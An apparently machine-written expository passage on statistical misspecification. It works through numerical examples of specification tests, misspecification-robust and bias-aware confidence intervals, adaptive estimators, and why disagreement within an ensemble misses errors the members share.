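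The theorem compares one exposure mapping with a more detailed one, and its assumptions mostly favour the researcher. Outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Each person has a fixed response to each pattern of treatment, so the only randomness is in the assignment, which the researcher may design in any way. The truth may differ from the simpler model by as much as the bounds on the outcomes allow. Even then, for every design, every test and any number of participants, the worst-case probability of rejecting a correct model and the worst-case probability of accepting a badly wrong one add up to at least 1. Rejecting at random, without using any data, gives a sum of exactly 1.

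The proof is easiest to follow when the treatment does nothing under the simpler model and the more detailed one allows each person to respond to their own treatment. In one world, a fair coin sets each person's outcome to −1 or 1, and treatment never changes it. In the other, a fair coin sets each person's outcome without treatment, and treatment always reverses it, so everyone has the largest possible effect. But whoever receives the treatment, the outcomes the researcher observes look like fair coin tosses in both worlds. Since no test can tell the two worlds apart on average over the coin tosses, none can do so in the worst case.

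This result concerns an unusual worst case. About half the people in the second world gain 2 from treatment and the rest lose 2, so the effects roughly cancel. A treatment that raised everybody's outcome would be easy to detect by comparing averages. The theorem rules out a test that works against every large departure, and Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers state which departures they care about and build tests for those.

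They construct one such test. Its null model is no interference, and its alternative is the linear-in-means model, in which a person's outcome can also depend linearly on the fraction of their neighbours who receive treatment. The slope can vary from person to person and can have either sign. The researcher must assign each person to treatment independently with the same probability, and the largest number of neighbours anyone has must grow more slowly than the fifth root of the number of participants. The basic version also requires everyone to have at least two neighbours. Under these conditions, both error rates go to zero as the experiment grows, for departures from the null model of any fixed size.

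The test requires linear responses because linearity rules out the sudden reversals in the coin example. If someone's outcome is −1 when no neighbours are treated and 1 when all of them are, linearity means it must be 0 when half are. The squared outcome is then smaller in the middle than at the ends, whichever sign the slope has. The test uses this pattern to estimate the average squared slope, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. In the coin example the squared outcome is always 1, so there is no such pattern to use. The test therefore depends on the assumption that responses are linear, and it doesn't check that assumption.

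### Testing the likely errors

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos defend specification testing as a way to investigate particular errors. In *Methodology in Practice* (2004), they regress the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 on a secret variable. The regression explains 99.5% of the variance, and the estimated slope is 79.5 standard errors from zero.

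One test counts the runs in the 35 residuals, where a run is a stretch of years in which they keep rising or keep falling. There are 18 runs, while a random sequence would have about 23 and would have so few only about 2% of the time. A standard test for correlation between successive errors also rejects the model. Many analysts would respond by adding that correlation to the model. The revised model passes the correlation test, but the secret variable still appears to matter enormously.

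Mayo and Spanos object that rejecting one model doesn't establish the particular alternative that the test compared it with. They group possible errors by whether they concern the shape of the distribution, dependence between observations, or change over time, and they use plots to decide what to test. In their example, a model predicts population from the number of pairs of shoes owned by Spanos's grandmother. The plots show that both variables simply rise over the years. Once the model includes a time trend and the population of the two previous years, the number of shoes contributes nothing detectable (p = 0.82).

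This answers the claim that specification tests are useless, but Freedman's view is milder. He writes in *Limits of Econometrics* that diagnostics might well be helpful and that researchers should probably report them more often. He objects that they work only when the breakdown is fairly localised or when strong theory limits the possible models, and that social scientists rarely have such theory. Mayo and Spanos accept that nobody can test for violations in every direction. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics and differ mainly over how often background knowledge is good enough to identify the likely errors.

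The shoe example is a favourable case because the analyst knew the order of the observations, and a trend over time is one of the first things to suspect in annual data. Without the dates, the analyst could not have used the runs test or the plots. Mayo and Spanos show that a well-chosen sequence of tests can find a serious error that routine practice misses. But they don't give a learner any way to know that its list of possible errors is complete, and without that knowledge it can't treat a passed test as proof that the model is right.

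### A curve that looks straight

Even a test for the right error can miss it if the data come from a range where the error is small. Suppose the learner has 1,000 observations of y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, but x is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The best line over that range is 0.2x − 0.0067. It is never more than 0.0067 from the curve, which is one fifteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

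To test for curvature, the learner adds an x² term and checks whether its coefficient differs significantly from zero. The true coefficient is 1, but the standard error of its estimate is about 1.06, so a 5% test rejects the straight line in only about 16% of samples. If the learner knew in advance that any curve must bend upwards, it could use a one-sided test, which would reject the line in about 24% of samples. No other test at the 5% level could do better. If the same number of observations were spread between −1 and 1, the estimate would typically be 94 standard errors from zero.

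At x = 1, the line predicts about 0.19, but the true mean is 1. The error is about 0.81, or 16 standard errors, since the prediction's standard error is about 0.05. Passing the test gave little reason to trust the line. A truly straight line passes 95% of the time and this curve passes 84% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the line over the curve by only 1.13. About 9,000 observations from the same narrow range would raise the test's power to 80%, but the error at x = 1 would then be nearly 50 standard errors.

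For predictions between 0 and 0.2, though, the learner loses almost nothing by keeping the line. In a similar example from Shalizi, where the true curve is nearly straight, a fitted line predicted new observations from the same range better than a smoother did until the sample size reached almost 500. The test and the extrapolation both fail because the curve has barely begun to bend where the learner has data. If the learner had kept the x² term regardless of the test, it would have reported a standard error of about 0.86 at x = 1. That is too large to be much use, but it reflects how little the data constrain the prediction there. Even this figure is right only because the true curve happens to be quadratic.

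### A perfect fit and a wrong answer

With enough data from the narrow range, the learner would eventually discover the curve. More data never reveals purely econometric misspecification. Andrews and colleagues define an econometric model as a set of pairs, each combining a value of the quantity of interest with a distribution of the data that could accompany it. The statistical model is the set of distributions alone. A specification test can check whether the real distribution is in that set, but not whether it is paired with the right value.

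In the earlier example, where only half the population ever receives a dose, the model has many testable consequences. It assumes that each person's outcome changes linearly with a random dose, so the variance of the outcome at a given dose must be a quadratic function of the dose. The data satisfy this condition and all the others, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the half that receives doses gains 1 unit per unit of dose on average and the other half would gain 3, the regression converges to 1, while the population average is 2. If the treatment were simply given or withheld, there would be almost nothing to test, because the model could match any distribution with finite, non-zero variances in the two groups.

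Missing data create the same difficulty. Analysts often assume that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on things they did observe. Hennig cites a proof by Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) that every model with this assumption has a counterpart without it that fits the observed data equally well. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey report their income, with an average of 40,000, and nothing is known about the rest. If the others earn the same on average, the population average is 40,000. If they average 90,000, it is 50,000. Both possibilities fit the reported incomes equally well, and a larger survey with the same pattern of refusals would not distinguish them.

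## Can data show how wrong a model is?

Suppose 80% of the people in a survey report their incomes, which average 40,000, and the rest refuse. These data alone can't determine the population average, but they can limit it if the analyst assumes something about the people who refused. If the missing incomes average between 0 and 100,000, the population average is between 32,000 and 52,000. Econometricians call this range the identified set, meaning all the values that the data and assumptions leave possible. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, says such analysis aims to make clear how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. Here the width of the range, 20,000, depends only on the refusal rate and the assumed limits on the missing incomes.

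An analyst can account for a model's errors by stating how wrong the model could be and working out which answers remain possible. Data can show only the minimum amount by which the model is wrong, so a learner can't fully measure its own misspecification from data.

### Three readings of one quantity

Andrews and colleagues, in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, derive this result for linear models. Let Y be a list of k numbers computed from the data, θ a list of p unknown quantities, and X a known matrix that links them. If the model is correct, Y = Xθ. To allow for misspecification, they write

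Y − Xθ = η,

where θ is the true value and η lists the errors in the model's k conditions. Because they treat the distribution of the data as known, η contains misspecification and no sampling noise.

Suppose three instruments measure the same quantity, and the analyst has averaged so many readings from each that random noise no longer matters. The averages are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1. Under the model all three equal θ, so X is a column of three ones and η lists the instruments' biases. Since all three averages differ, at least two instruments must be biased.

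The J-statistic is the smallest sum of squared errors that any value of θ can achieve. (In general the analyst chooses a weighting matrix W that makes some conditions count for more than others. Here all three count equally.) The best fit is the mean, 1.1, which is therefore the pseudo-true value, and J = 0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02. For any other θ, the sum of squared errors is

‖η‖² = J + 3(θ − 1.1)².

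The last term can't be negative, so the total size of the errors, ‖η‖, is at least √J, or about 0.14. It has no upper bound, because θ could be anything. If the true value is 6.1, the same readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 mean that the instruments' biases are −5.1, −4.9 and −5.0, with a total size of 8.66.

The formula splits the misspecification into two parts. Differences between the biases produce the disagreement that J measures, while the average bias moves all the readings together and leaves J unchanged. Andrews and colleagues call these the detectable and undetectable components. They are perpendicular, so the size of one puts no limit on the size of the other. The error in the answer, which is the distance between the pseudo-true value and the truth, depends only on the undetectable component.

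### Worse misfit, narrower answer

To get a finite range for θ, the analyst can assume that ‖η‖ is at most some number d. The identified set then contains every θ for which J + 3(θ − 1.1)² is at most d², an interval around 1.1 with half-width √((d² − J)/3). With d = 0.2, the half-width is 0.08.

If the instruments had disagreed more, with readings of about 0.97, 1.23 and 1.10, J would rise to 0.035 and the half-width would fall to 0.04. The model would fit worse, but the answer would look twice as precise. If J reached 0.04, the set would be a single point. The data would contradict the assumed bound only if J exceeded 0.04, because the set would then be empty.

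The arithmetic is correct if the analyst really knows d, the bound on total error. The more of the allowed error the disagreement between instruments accounts for, the less is left for error they share, so the interval narrows. But hardly anybody knows such a bound exactly. Someone who assumed a total error of at most 0.2 and then found that it was at least 0.19 would have more reason to doubt the bound than to trust the narrower interval.

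Economists meet the same problem in models built from moment inequalities, which require certain averages to be at least zero instead of exactly zero. Suppose an analyst believes that one instrument can only read too low and another only too high. If they read 1.0 and 1.2, the true value must lie between those readings, and that range is called the identified set. But suppose the analyst is wrong about the first instrument, and it reads 1.35 when the true value is 1.1. No number is both above 1.35 and below 1.2, so the identified set is empty.

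A confidence set also allows for sampling noise, and this allowance can hide the contradiction. If each reading has a standard error of 0.05 and the analyst allows 1.645 standard errors on each side, the set runs from about 1.27 to 1.28. With a first reading of 1.0, it would have run from 0.92 to 1.28. The faulty instrument has made the set about 25 times narrower, and the true value is far outside it.

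Andrews and Kwon, in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, show that standard confidence sets suffer from spurious precision when the identified set is empty. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that readers may wrongly conclude from these narrow sets that the data are highly informative.

Both papers construct confidence sets that remain valid when the model is wrong, but the sets are for pseudo-true values. Andrews and Kwon, for instance, relax the inequalities just enough for some value to satisfy them all. In the example, relaxing both by 0.075 leaves only 1.275. A confidence set around 1.275 would have a sensible width for the noise, but it would still exclude 1.1 if the readings were precise enough.

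### An interval that widens with misfit

Andrews and colleagues propose an interval for the true value that widens as the fit gets worse. It is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its half-width is

t × √(J/(k − p)) × σ.

Here t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. The factor σ depends on X and W and equals 1/√3 for three equally weighted readings. At the 95% level, t is 4.30, so the half-width is 4.30 × 0.1 × 0.577, or about 0.25, and the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.35.

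| J | Half-width of the identified set, d = 0.2 | Half-width of the 95% interval of Andrews and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.040 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.050 | empty | 0.39 |

The formula is the ordinary t-interval that textbooks give for the mean of three noisy measurements. What is new is its use. There is no noise in this example, and the interval is meant to cover the true value, however large the misspecification is. (A sandwich covariance, by contrast, would describe only the sampling error around the pseudo-true value, which is zero here.)

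This result depends on a strong assumption, which Andrews and colleagues call rotation invariance. The three biases define an arrow in three-dimensional space. With equal weights, rotation invariance means that before seeing the readings, the analyst considers every direction of the arrow equally likely. The arrow's length can have any distribution. For example, independent normal biases with mean zero and the same spread satisfy this condition.

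All three biases are equal along one line in this space, and an arrow close to that line represents instruments that are wrong by nearly the same amount. The 95% interval misses the true value only if the arrow lies within about 18 degrees of the line, which happens 5% of the time if its direction is random. Doubling the arrow's length doubles the common bias, but it also doubles the disagreement between the instruments and the width of the interval. The method therefore needs an assumption about the direction of the misspecification instead of a limit on its size.

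The 95% is also an average over the analyst's prior, taken before any data arrive. After seeing the data, two people who both accept rotation invariance can disagree completely about whether a particular interval contains the truth, because the assumption hardly restricts their prior beliefs about θ. Andrews and colleagues point out that the whole number line is the only interval guaranteed some minimum probability of being right, after seeing the data, under every prior that satisfies the assumption.

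### Adding 5 to every reading

Suppose the true value is 1.1 and somebody adds 5 to all three readings, which become 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1. The readings still differ from each other by the same amounts, so J stays at 0.02 and the half-width at 0.25. The interval now runs from 5.85 to 6.35 and misses the true value by almost 5.

Under rotation invariance this would be extraordinary bad luck. The arrow of biases lies within one degree of the line of equal biases, which a random direction would do about once in 7,500 times. But if a technician had calibrated all three instruments against the same faulty standard, nearly equal biases are what anyone would expect. The assumption fails because a common cause makes some directions far more likely than others. (The same worry applies to an ensemble whose members share an error.)

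Even a much weaker common cause makes the interval less likely to cover the true value. Suppose the biases are normal with mean zero and equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval covers the true value in 84% of cases instead of 95%. Coverage falls to 50% at 0.9 and to 17% at 0.99.

An analyst who knew the correlation could correct the interval by changing the weighting matrix, which Andrews and colleagues expect researchers to choose to reflect their beliefs about which kinds of misspecification are likely. At a correlation of 0.9, the appropriate weights widen the original interval from 1.1 ± 0.25 to 1.1 ± 1.31 and restore coverage to 95%. But the analyst can't learn the correlation from the readings, because Hennig proved that for normal observations with equal correlations, no test can distinguish one value of the correlation from another.

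The two instrumental variables that affected the same 40% of people have the same problem. Both give an estimate of 2, so J is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 2, far from the population average of 0.8. With only one instrumental variable, k − p is zero and the formula gives no interval.

### How small doubts change the posterior

A Bayesian can put a specific prior on the biases and compute a posterior for θ instead of reporting this interval. In the example of the three readings, even a small change to that prior can stop the posterior from concentrating on the pseudo-true value.

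Suppose the Bayesian believes that the three biases are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, and has no prior opinion about θ. After the original readings, the posterior for θ is centred on 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.012. Two of the readings are 0.1 from the centre, which is five times the assumed standard deviation. This doesn't widen the posterior, because its width depends only on the assumed spread of the biases.

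If the Bayesian instead gives a 1% prior probability to the biases having a standard deviation of 1, more than 99.99% of the posterior probability moves to that value, because the observed disagreement is so improbable with a standard deviation of 0.02. The posterior standard deviation of θ rises to 0.58, fifty times what it was. Even a prior probability of one in a million would move about 97% of the posterior. Andrews and colleagues prove the general version for priors that mix a main part and a fixed alternative, where the alternative gives every possible error a positive density. If J is above zero, then as the main part assumes ever smaller misspecification, the alternative eventually determines the whole posterior, however little weight it has in the prior. They compare the effect to a specification test that rejects the narrow prior in favour of the wide one.

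The shape of the prior matters even without such a mixture. With a normal prior whose spread is tiny, a Bayesian who learns that the total misspecification is at least 0.14 concludes that it is hardly any larger. That puts θ very close to 1.1, the only value at which the total would be exactly √J. With a heavy-tailed prior, such as a t distribution, the same Bayesian concludes that the total could easily be several times 0.14. The posterior then stays wide, and its spread grows with √J, even if misspecification is typically negligible under the prior. The three readings barely help the Bayesian choose between these priors, because they provide only one draw of the biases.

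### Intervals with an assumed limit on bias

Armstrong and Kolesár (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, restrict the size of the errors and, in the simplest case, leave their direction open. Their interval is called bias-aware because it allows for the largest bias that the analyst considers possible. If s is the standard error of the estimate and b is the largest possible bias, the interval is

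estimate ± cv(b/s) × s.

The critical value cv(b/s) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean b/s and standard deviation 1. It is the usual 1.96 when there is no bias and rises to 2.65 when the bias is as large as the standard error.

Suppose the analyst has taken only a few readings from each instrument, so their mean of 1.1 has a standard error of 0.05. The analyst also assumes that no instrument has a bias larger than M. In the worst case, all three instruments are biased by M in the same direction, so b = M.

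| Largest bias allowed (M) | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.08 |

The interval is a little shorter than one that adds M to the usual margin of error. When M = 0.05, adding M gives a margin of 0.148 instead of 0.132, which is wider than necessary because the estimate can't be too high and too low at the same time. The interval's width depends on M and s but not on J, so more disagreement doesn't shrink the interval, although it did shrink the identified set.

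The interval also handles errors shared by all the readings, which are the worst case. Adding 5 to every reading does not reduce the interval's coverage if M is at least 5 plus whatever biases the instruments already had. But an interval with a half-width of more than 5 is of little use for a quantity near 1, and an analyst who had no reason to suspect the faulty standard would not have chosen one that wide.

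In models with many conditions, the analyst can shorten the interval by giving less weight to the conditions suspected of being wrong. Armstrong and Kolesár did this in a model of the demand for cars, and the largest reductions in their main specifications were by a factor of three or more. Their theory assumes that the misspecification is about as large as the sampling error, which makes a complicated model approximately linear. For larger errors, they suggest computing a separate interval for every permitted set of errors and reporting the union of these intervals.

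### Why the limit can't come from the data

One objection is that M is a guess. An analyst might first set M at a cautious limit of 0.2, find that the instruments agree closely, and then want to lower M and report a shorter interval.

Armstrong and Kolesár prove that using the data to shorten the interval gains little. Their theorem covers any convex set of possible errors that also contains the negative of each error. If a 95% interval keeps its coverage for all errors up to the cautious limit, its average length in large samples is at least 71.7% of the bias-aware interval's length, even when the model is exactly right. In many applications the potential saving is even smaller.

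For example, if the three instruments each have a bias of 0.2, they agree exactly as closely as they would with no bias. A method that reported a much shorter interval whenever the instruments agreed would do so in both cases, and in the biased case the interval would usually miss the true value.

The result is starker if the analyst knows that one instrument is unbiased and knows nothing about the other two. The ordinary interval from the trusted instrument alone is then already nearly the best possible. The analyst can therefore gain little by also using the other two when they agree with it, even though their agreement looks like evidence that they are unbiased. Another valid interval can be at most about 15% shorter on average, and only if the analyst has guessed the true value in advance. That interval must be longer on average for some other true values.

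So the limit has to come from knowledge of the application, such as how the manufacturer calibrated the instruments. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend plotting the interval for a range of values of M, or reporting the smallest M at which a finding no longer holds. In the example, the conclusion that θ exceeds 0.9 holds as long as no bias is larger than about 0.12. They also recommend reporting a lower confidence limit for M, based on a generalised J-test, to check that the values considered are not too small. With the noise assumed here, that check would not help much, because unbiased instruments could easily disagree as much as these three do, so the readings don't rule out M = 0.

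*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2018) also widens intervals to allow for the worst possible bias, but it bases the limit on how hard the error is to detect. The analyst chooses a probability of failing to tell the model from an alternative using the data, and that probability determines how far the alternatives can be from the model. This makes the limit easier to interpret, especially in a complicated model where the units of M are not intuitive. But the chosen probability is a convention, and it gives no reason to think that the real error lies within the limit.

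One of their applications shows how easily data can miss a model's error. They examine a model's predictions of how school attendance would change under a Mexican programme that pays families to keep their children in school. The model was estimated on villages outside the programme. Taking part might carry a stigma that changes how much families value schooling. Nobody in those villages experiences that stigma, so their data alone can't show how strong it is.

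### Adapting the estimate

The data can do more to improve a single best guess than to shorten an interval. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) considers a researcher who has two estimates of the same quantity. The cautious estimate is unbiased but noisy, while the restricted one relies on an extra assumption that makes it more precise but possibly biased.

Their main example is the effect of newspapers on turnout in American presidential elections. A restricted estimate, which can be biased if the effect varies between counties and over time, suggests that an additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A more cautious estimate that allows for such variation gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. The difference between the two is a noisy measurement of the restricted estimate's bias. It is about 1.7 standard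 errors from zero, so a conventional test at the 5% level would not reject the restricted model, and a researcher who relied on the test would ignore the possible bias.

Armstrong and colleagues instead combine the estimates. The simpler of their two methods moves the cautious estimate towards the restricted one by 0.64 standard errors of the difference between them, or by the whole difference if that is smaller. One standard error of the difference is about 0.1, so the combined estimate is roughly 0.36. The number 0.64 depends on how much more precise the restricted estimate is.

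The benchmark for these methods is a hypothetical oracle that knows the size of the bias, but not its sign, and combines the estimates in the best way for a bias of that size. The best possible method's mean squared error is never more than 44% above the oracle's, and the simpler method's is never more than 46% above it. Choosing between the estimates with a conventional test can produce a mean squared error 134% above the oracle's. If the restricted estimate is unbiased, the adaptive methods have a mean squared error about 40% below that of the cautious estimate. But if the bias is large, the best adaptive method can have a mean squared error up to 39% above that of the cautious estimate.

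None of this applies to confidence intervals. Armstrong and colleagues state that adaptive confidence intervals do not exist in their setting. Any interval that is valid for every possible bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the ordinary interval around the cautious estimate, even if the bias is close to zero. They therefore calculate how coverage varies with the bias for several intervals in the newspaper example.

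| Interval | Half-width, in percentage points | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the cautious estimate | 0.27 | 95% | 95% |
| Around the restricted estimate | 0.18 | 0% | 95% |
| Chosen by a specification test | 0.18 or 0.27 | 67% | 95% |
| Around the simpler adaptive estimate | 0.27 | 93% | 98% |
| Around the simpler adaptive estimate, shortened | 0.23 | 87% | 95% |

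A researcher might reasonably prefer the adaptive estimate, with coverage between 93% and 98%, to the cautious one, with coverage of exactly 95%. But the researcher can't know where in that range the coverage falls, because it depends on the unknown bias. For the same reason, Armstrong and colleagues report no standard error for the adaptive estimates. The method reduces the worst-case error relative to the oracle, but the researcher still can't determine how large the error is.

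Adaptive estimation also needs an unbiased estimate to start from, which the person with the three instruments doesn't have. If newspapers tended to open in counties where turnout was about to rise anyway, both estimates could be too high. Any error they shared would cancel in the difference between them, so it would go undetected and remain in the adaptive estimate.

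## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure?

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in machine learning also misses shared errors. It measures the disagreement, or spread, among the predictions of an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. If every model is wrong in the same direction by the same amount, the spread is zero.

### Where the spread comes from

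In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several neural networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. For a numerical outcome, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means. Researchers usually interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

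Other methods approximate the Bayesian posterior over a network's weights, which is too complicated to compute exactly. A Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights and places a normal distribution around them, whose width depends on the curvature of the log posterior at that point. Variational inference chooses a simpler type of distribution and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible, usually by minimizing KL divergence. Both methods then draw sets of weights from the approximate posterior and compare their predictions.

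Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, is a form of variational inference that takes little computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani also apply it at prediction time. They pass the same input through the network many times and add the variance of the outputs to a noise term.

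The spread of an ensemble's predictions can be a useful warning. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa and tested them far outside the data. An ordinary network made an implausible prediction with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also made an implausible prediction, but with a wide spread. The spread works as a warning when the model family contains many functions that fit the data and diverge elsewhere.

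Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, though, that all four methods search over the weights of a fixed architecture. If no setting of the weights reproduces the truth, no member can. The average of the members may lie outside the family of models the architecture can represent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect ensembles to do better than Bayesian averaging when the truth lies outside the family, because Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the family is true and tries to find it. But the average of several straight lines is another straight line, so averaging can't take them outside their family. The members of a deep ensemble of straight lines wouldn't even disagree, since least squares has one best line for each dataset and training reaches it from any starting point.

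### Splitting the average loss

Suppose m members predict q₁, …, qₘ when the truth is y, and let q̄ be their average. Each member's error is

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from q̄ average to zero, which leaves

average of (qᵢ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)².

Under squared loss, the members' average loss equals their disagreement plus the loss of the pooled prediction. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and extends it to other losses.

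Suppose the truth is 10 and three members predict 13, 14 and 15. Their squared errors are 9, 16 and 25, which average 16.67. The pooled prediction, 14, has a squared error of 16, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.67, or 4% of the average squared error. If the truth were 14, the disagreement would still be 0.67, but the pooled prediction would be right. Disagreement is a lower limit on the members' average squared error. It sets no upper or lower limit on the error of the pooled prediction, which is the one people normally use.

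More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a better ensemble. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but their pooled predictions were worse because the individual networks were so much less accurate.

### Probabilities instead of numbers

A language model's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Geometric pooling splits this loss in the same way. It averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the results so that the pooled probabilities add up to 1:

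log q̄(y) = average of log qᵢ(y) − log Z.

Here Z is the sum of the pooled probabilities before rescaling. Rearranging gives

average of [−log qᵢ(y)] = −log Z + [−log q̄(y)].

The disagreement term, −log Z, is the same whichever token comes next. It equals the average of KL(q̄‖qᵢ) over the members, so it is zero only if all the members agree.

Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 80% and another gives it 50%. The geometric pool gives it 2/3, and its log loss is about 0.05 lower than the members' average loss whether or not the event happens. An ordinary average would give it 65%. The reduction would then be about 0.03 if the event happened and 0.10 if it didn't, so calculating it would require knowing the outcome as well as the predictions.

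Even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict every token, so part of the loss is irreducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtract that part from both sides and call the disagreement the visible part of the members' reducible loss. The invisible part is the pooled prediction's own reducible loss. In the example, the visible part is 0.05 whether the true probability is 2/3 or 20%, but the invisible part is zero in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

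The most common measure of disagreement for probabilities, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), also misses shared error. It subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction. A prediction's entropy is the average log loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. Suppose every member gives 50% to an event with a true probability of 99%. BALD is then zero, and the usual interpretation assigns the whole entropy of 0.69 to aleatoric uncertainty, when the true aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.06.

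When the loss counts mistakes, Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of pooling always depends on which answer is right. If three of five classifiers vote for A and two for B, taking the majority cuts the error rate from an average of 40% to zero if A is right, but raises it from an average of 60% to 100% if B is right.

### The correlation floor

Adding more members removes only some of the error. Imagine repeating the whole procedure with new data and new training runs. Let σ² be the variance of one member's prediction across these repetitions, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members. The variance of their average contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m², so

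variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With a correlation of 0.5 between members, averaging five reduces the variance to 60% of a single member's and averaging 100 reduces it to 50.5%, but adding more members can't reduce it below 50%.

O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves an equivalent formula for random forests, which average many decision trees, and attributes the floor to the trees reusing the same observations and tending to learn similar rules. The second cause remains even if no two trees share any observations. According to *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026), random forests randomise how they build each tree in order to make ρ as small as possible without adding much bias.

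The same algebra gives an expected disagreement of σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m. In a large ensemble this is about (1 − ρ)σ², while the variance left in the average is about ρσ². For a given σ², a higher correlation makes the members agree more and their average less reliable. One set of predictions can't reveal ρ, just as the three instruments could not reveal a bias they shared.

The networks in a deep ensemble are trained from independent random starts, so any correlation between them comes from the data they share. Averaging more networks therefore cannot remove the variance due to having drawn one dataset and not another, and disagreement measures only the variance due to training. If each network had its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the data, disagreement would also include some of the variance due to the dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues decided against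 this because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations, and it made their predictions worse.

Bias adds to this floor. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that an ensemble of randomised models has the same bias as any one of them. The expected squared distance between the pooled prediction and the true mean can't fall below the squared bias plus ρσ², however many members the ensemble has.

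### How bias turns into noise

The flat line's estimated noise variance is about 0.099, but only 0.01 of that is real noise. The other 0.089 is the average squared distance between the line and the curve. Lines fitted to separate samples of 10,000 observations differ at x = 1 by only about 0.007, roughly a hundredth of the error they share.

Deep ensembles allow the noise level to vary with x. Jiménez and colleagues use a derivation by Zhang and colleagues (2024) to show that the expected estimate is

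true noise variance + (true mean − fitted mean)².

If a learner kept the flat line and estimated the noise separately at each x, it would report a variance of 0.01 where the line crosses the curve and about 0.454 at x = 1. Its 95% interval for one new outcome at x = 1 would then be wide enough. But averaging repeated observations reduces noise without reducing bias. For the mean of 100 outcomes at x = 1, the learner would report a standard deviation of 0.067, while its prediction would be off by 0.667.

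The mistake can also slow learning. Under the likelihood that deep ensembles use, each observation pulls on the fitted mean in proportion to its error divided by the noise variance. Reporting a variance of 0.454 instead of 0.01 makes that pull 45 times weaker where the fit most needs to change. A user who mistakes the 0.454 for real noise also has no reason to collect more data or try fitting a curve.

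Whether this is a mistake depends on the definition of aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, discuss nearly the same case, a linear model fitted to quadratic data. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen family, even with unlimited data, which makes 0.099 correct. Others count only the variation in the outcome itself, which is 0.01. The first definition is consistent, but it makes "irreducible" a misleading word, since adding an x² term would remove 90% of the 0.099.

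In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Disagreement may then rank inputs sensibly from easy to hard while its size is badly wrong.

### What a deep ensemble leaves out

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the rapidly oscillating curve that their regularised networks failed to follow. They had generated the data themselves, so they could draw 20 new datasets and train 10 networks on each. This let them measure how much predictions vary across both datasets and training runs. They compared the result with an ordinary deep ensemble of 10 networks.

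| Training examples | Variance reported by the deep ensemble | Variance over new data and new training runs | Ensemble's average deviation from the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.147 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the total variance, which itself leaves out bias. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the missing variance to the ensemble's use of a single dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also find that training contributes more variance than the data at almost every x, so ignoring the data should omit less than half of the total. A bootstrapped ensemble's estimate was no better, at 0.006.

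Jiménez and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, which they split into 100 separate training sets, with five networks trained on each. The variance of the predicted log duration across all 500 networks was 0.0129, of which training accounted for 0.0096. A deep ensemble gave 0.0083, close to the training component. Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.0106, a Laplace approximation 0.0137 and variational inference 0.0055. The taxi data are less informative about bias, because nobody knows the true expected duration of a trip. The benchmark for the noise came from networks trained on all the data, so it would include any bias those networks shared.

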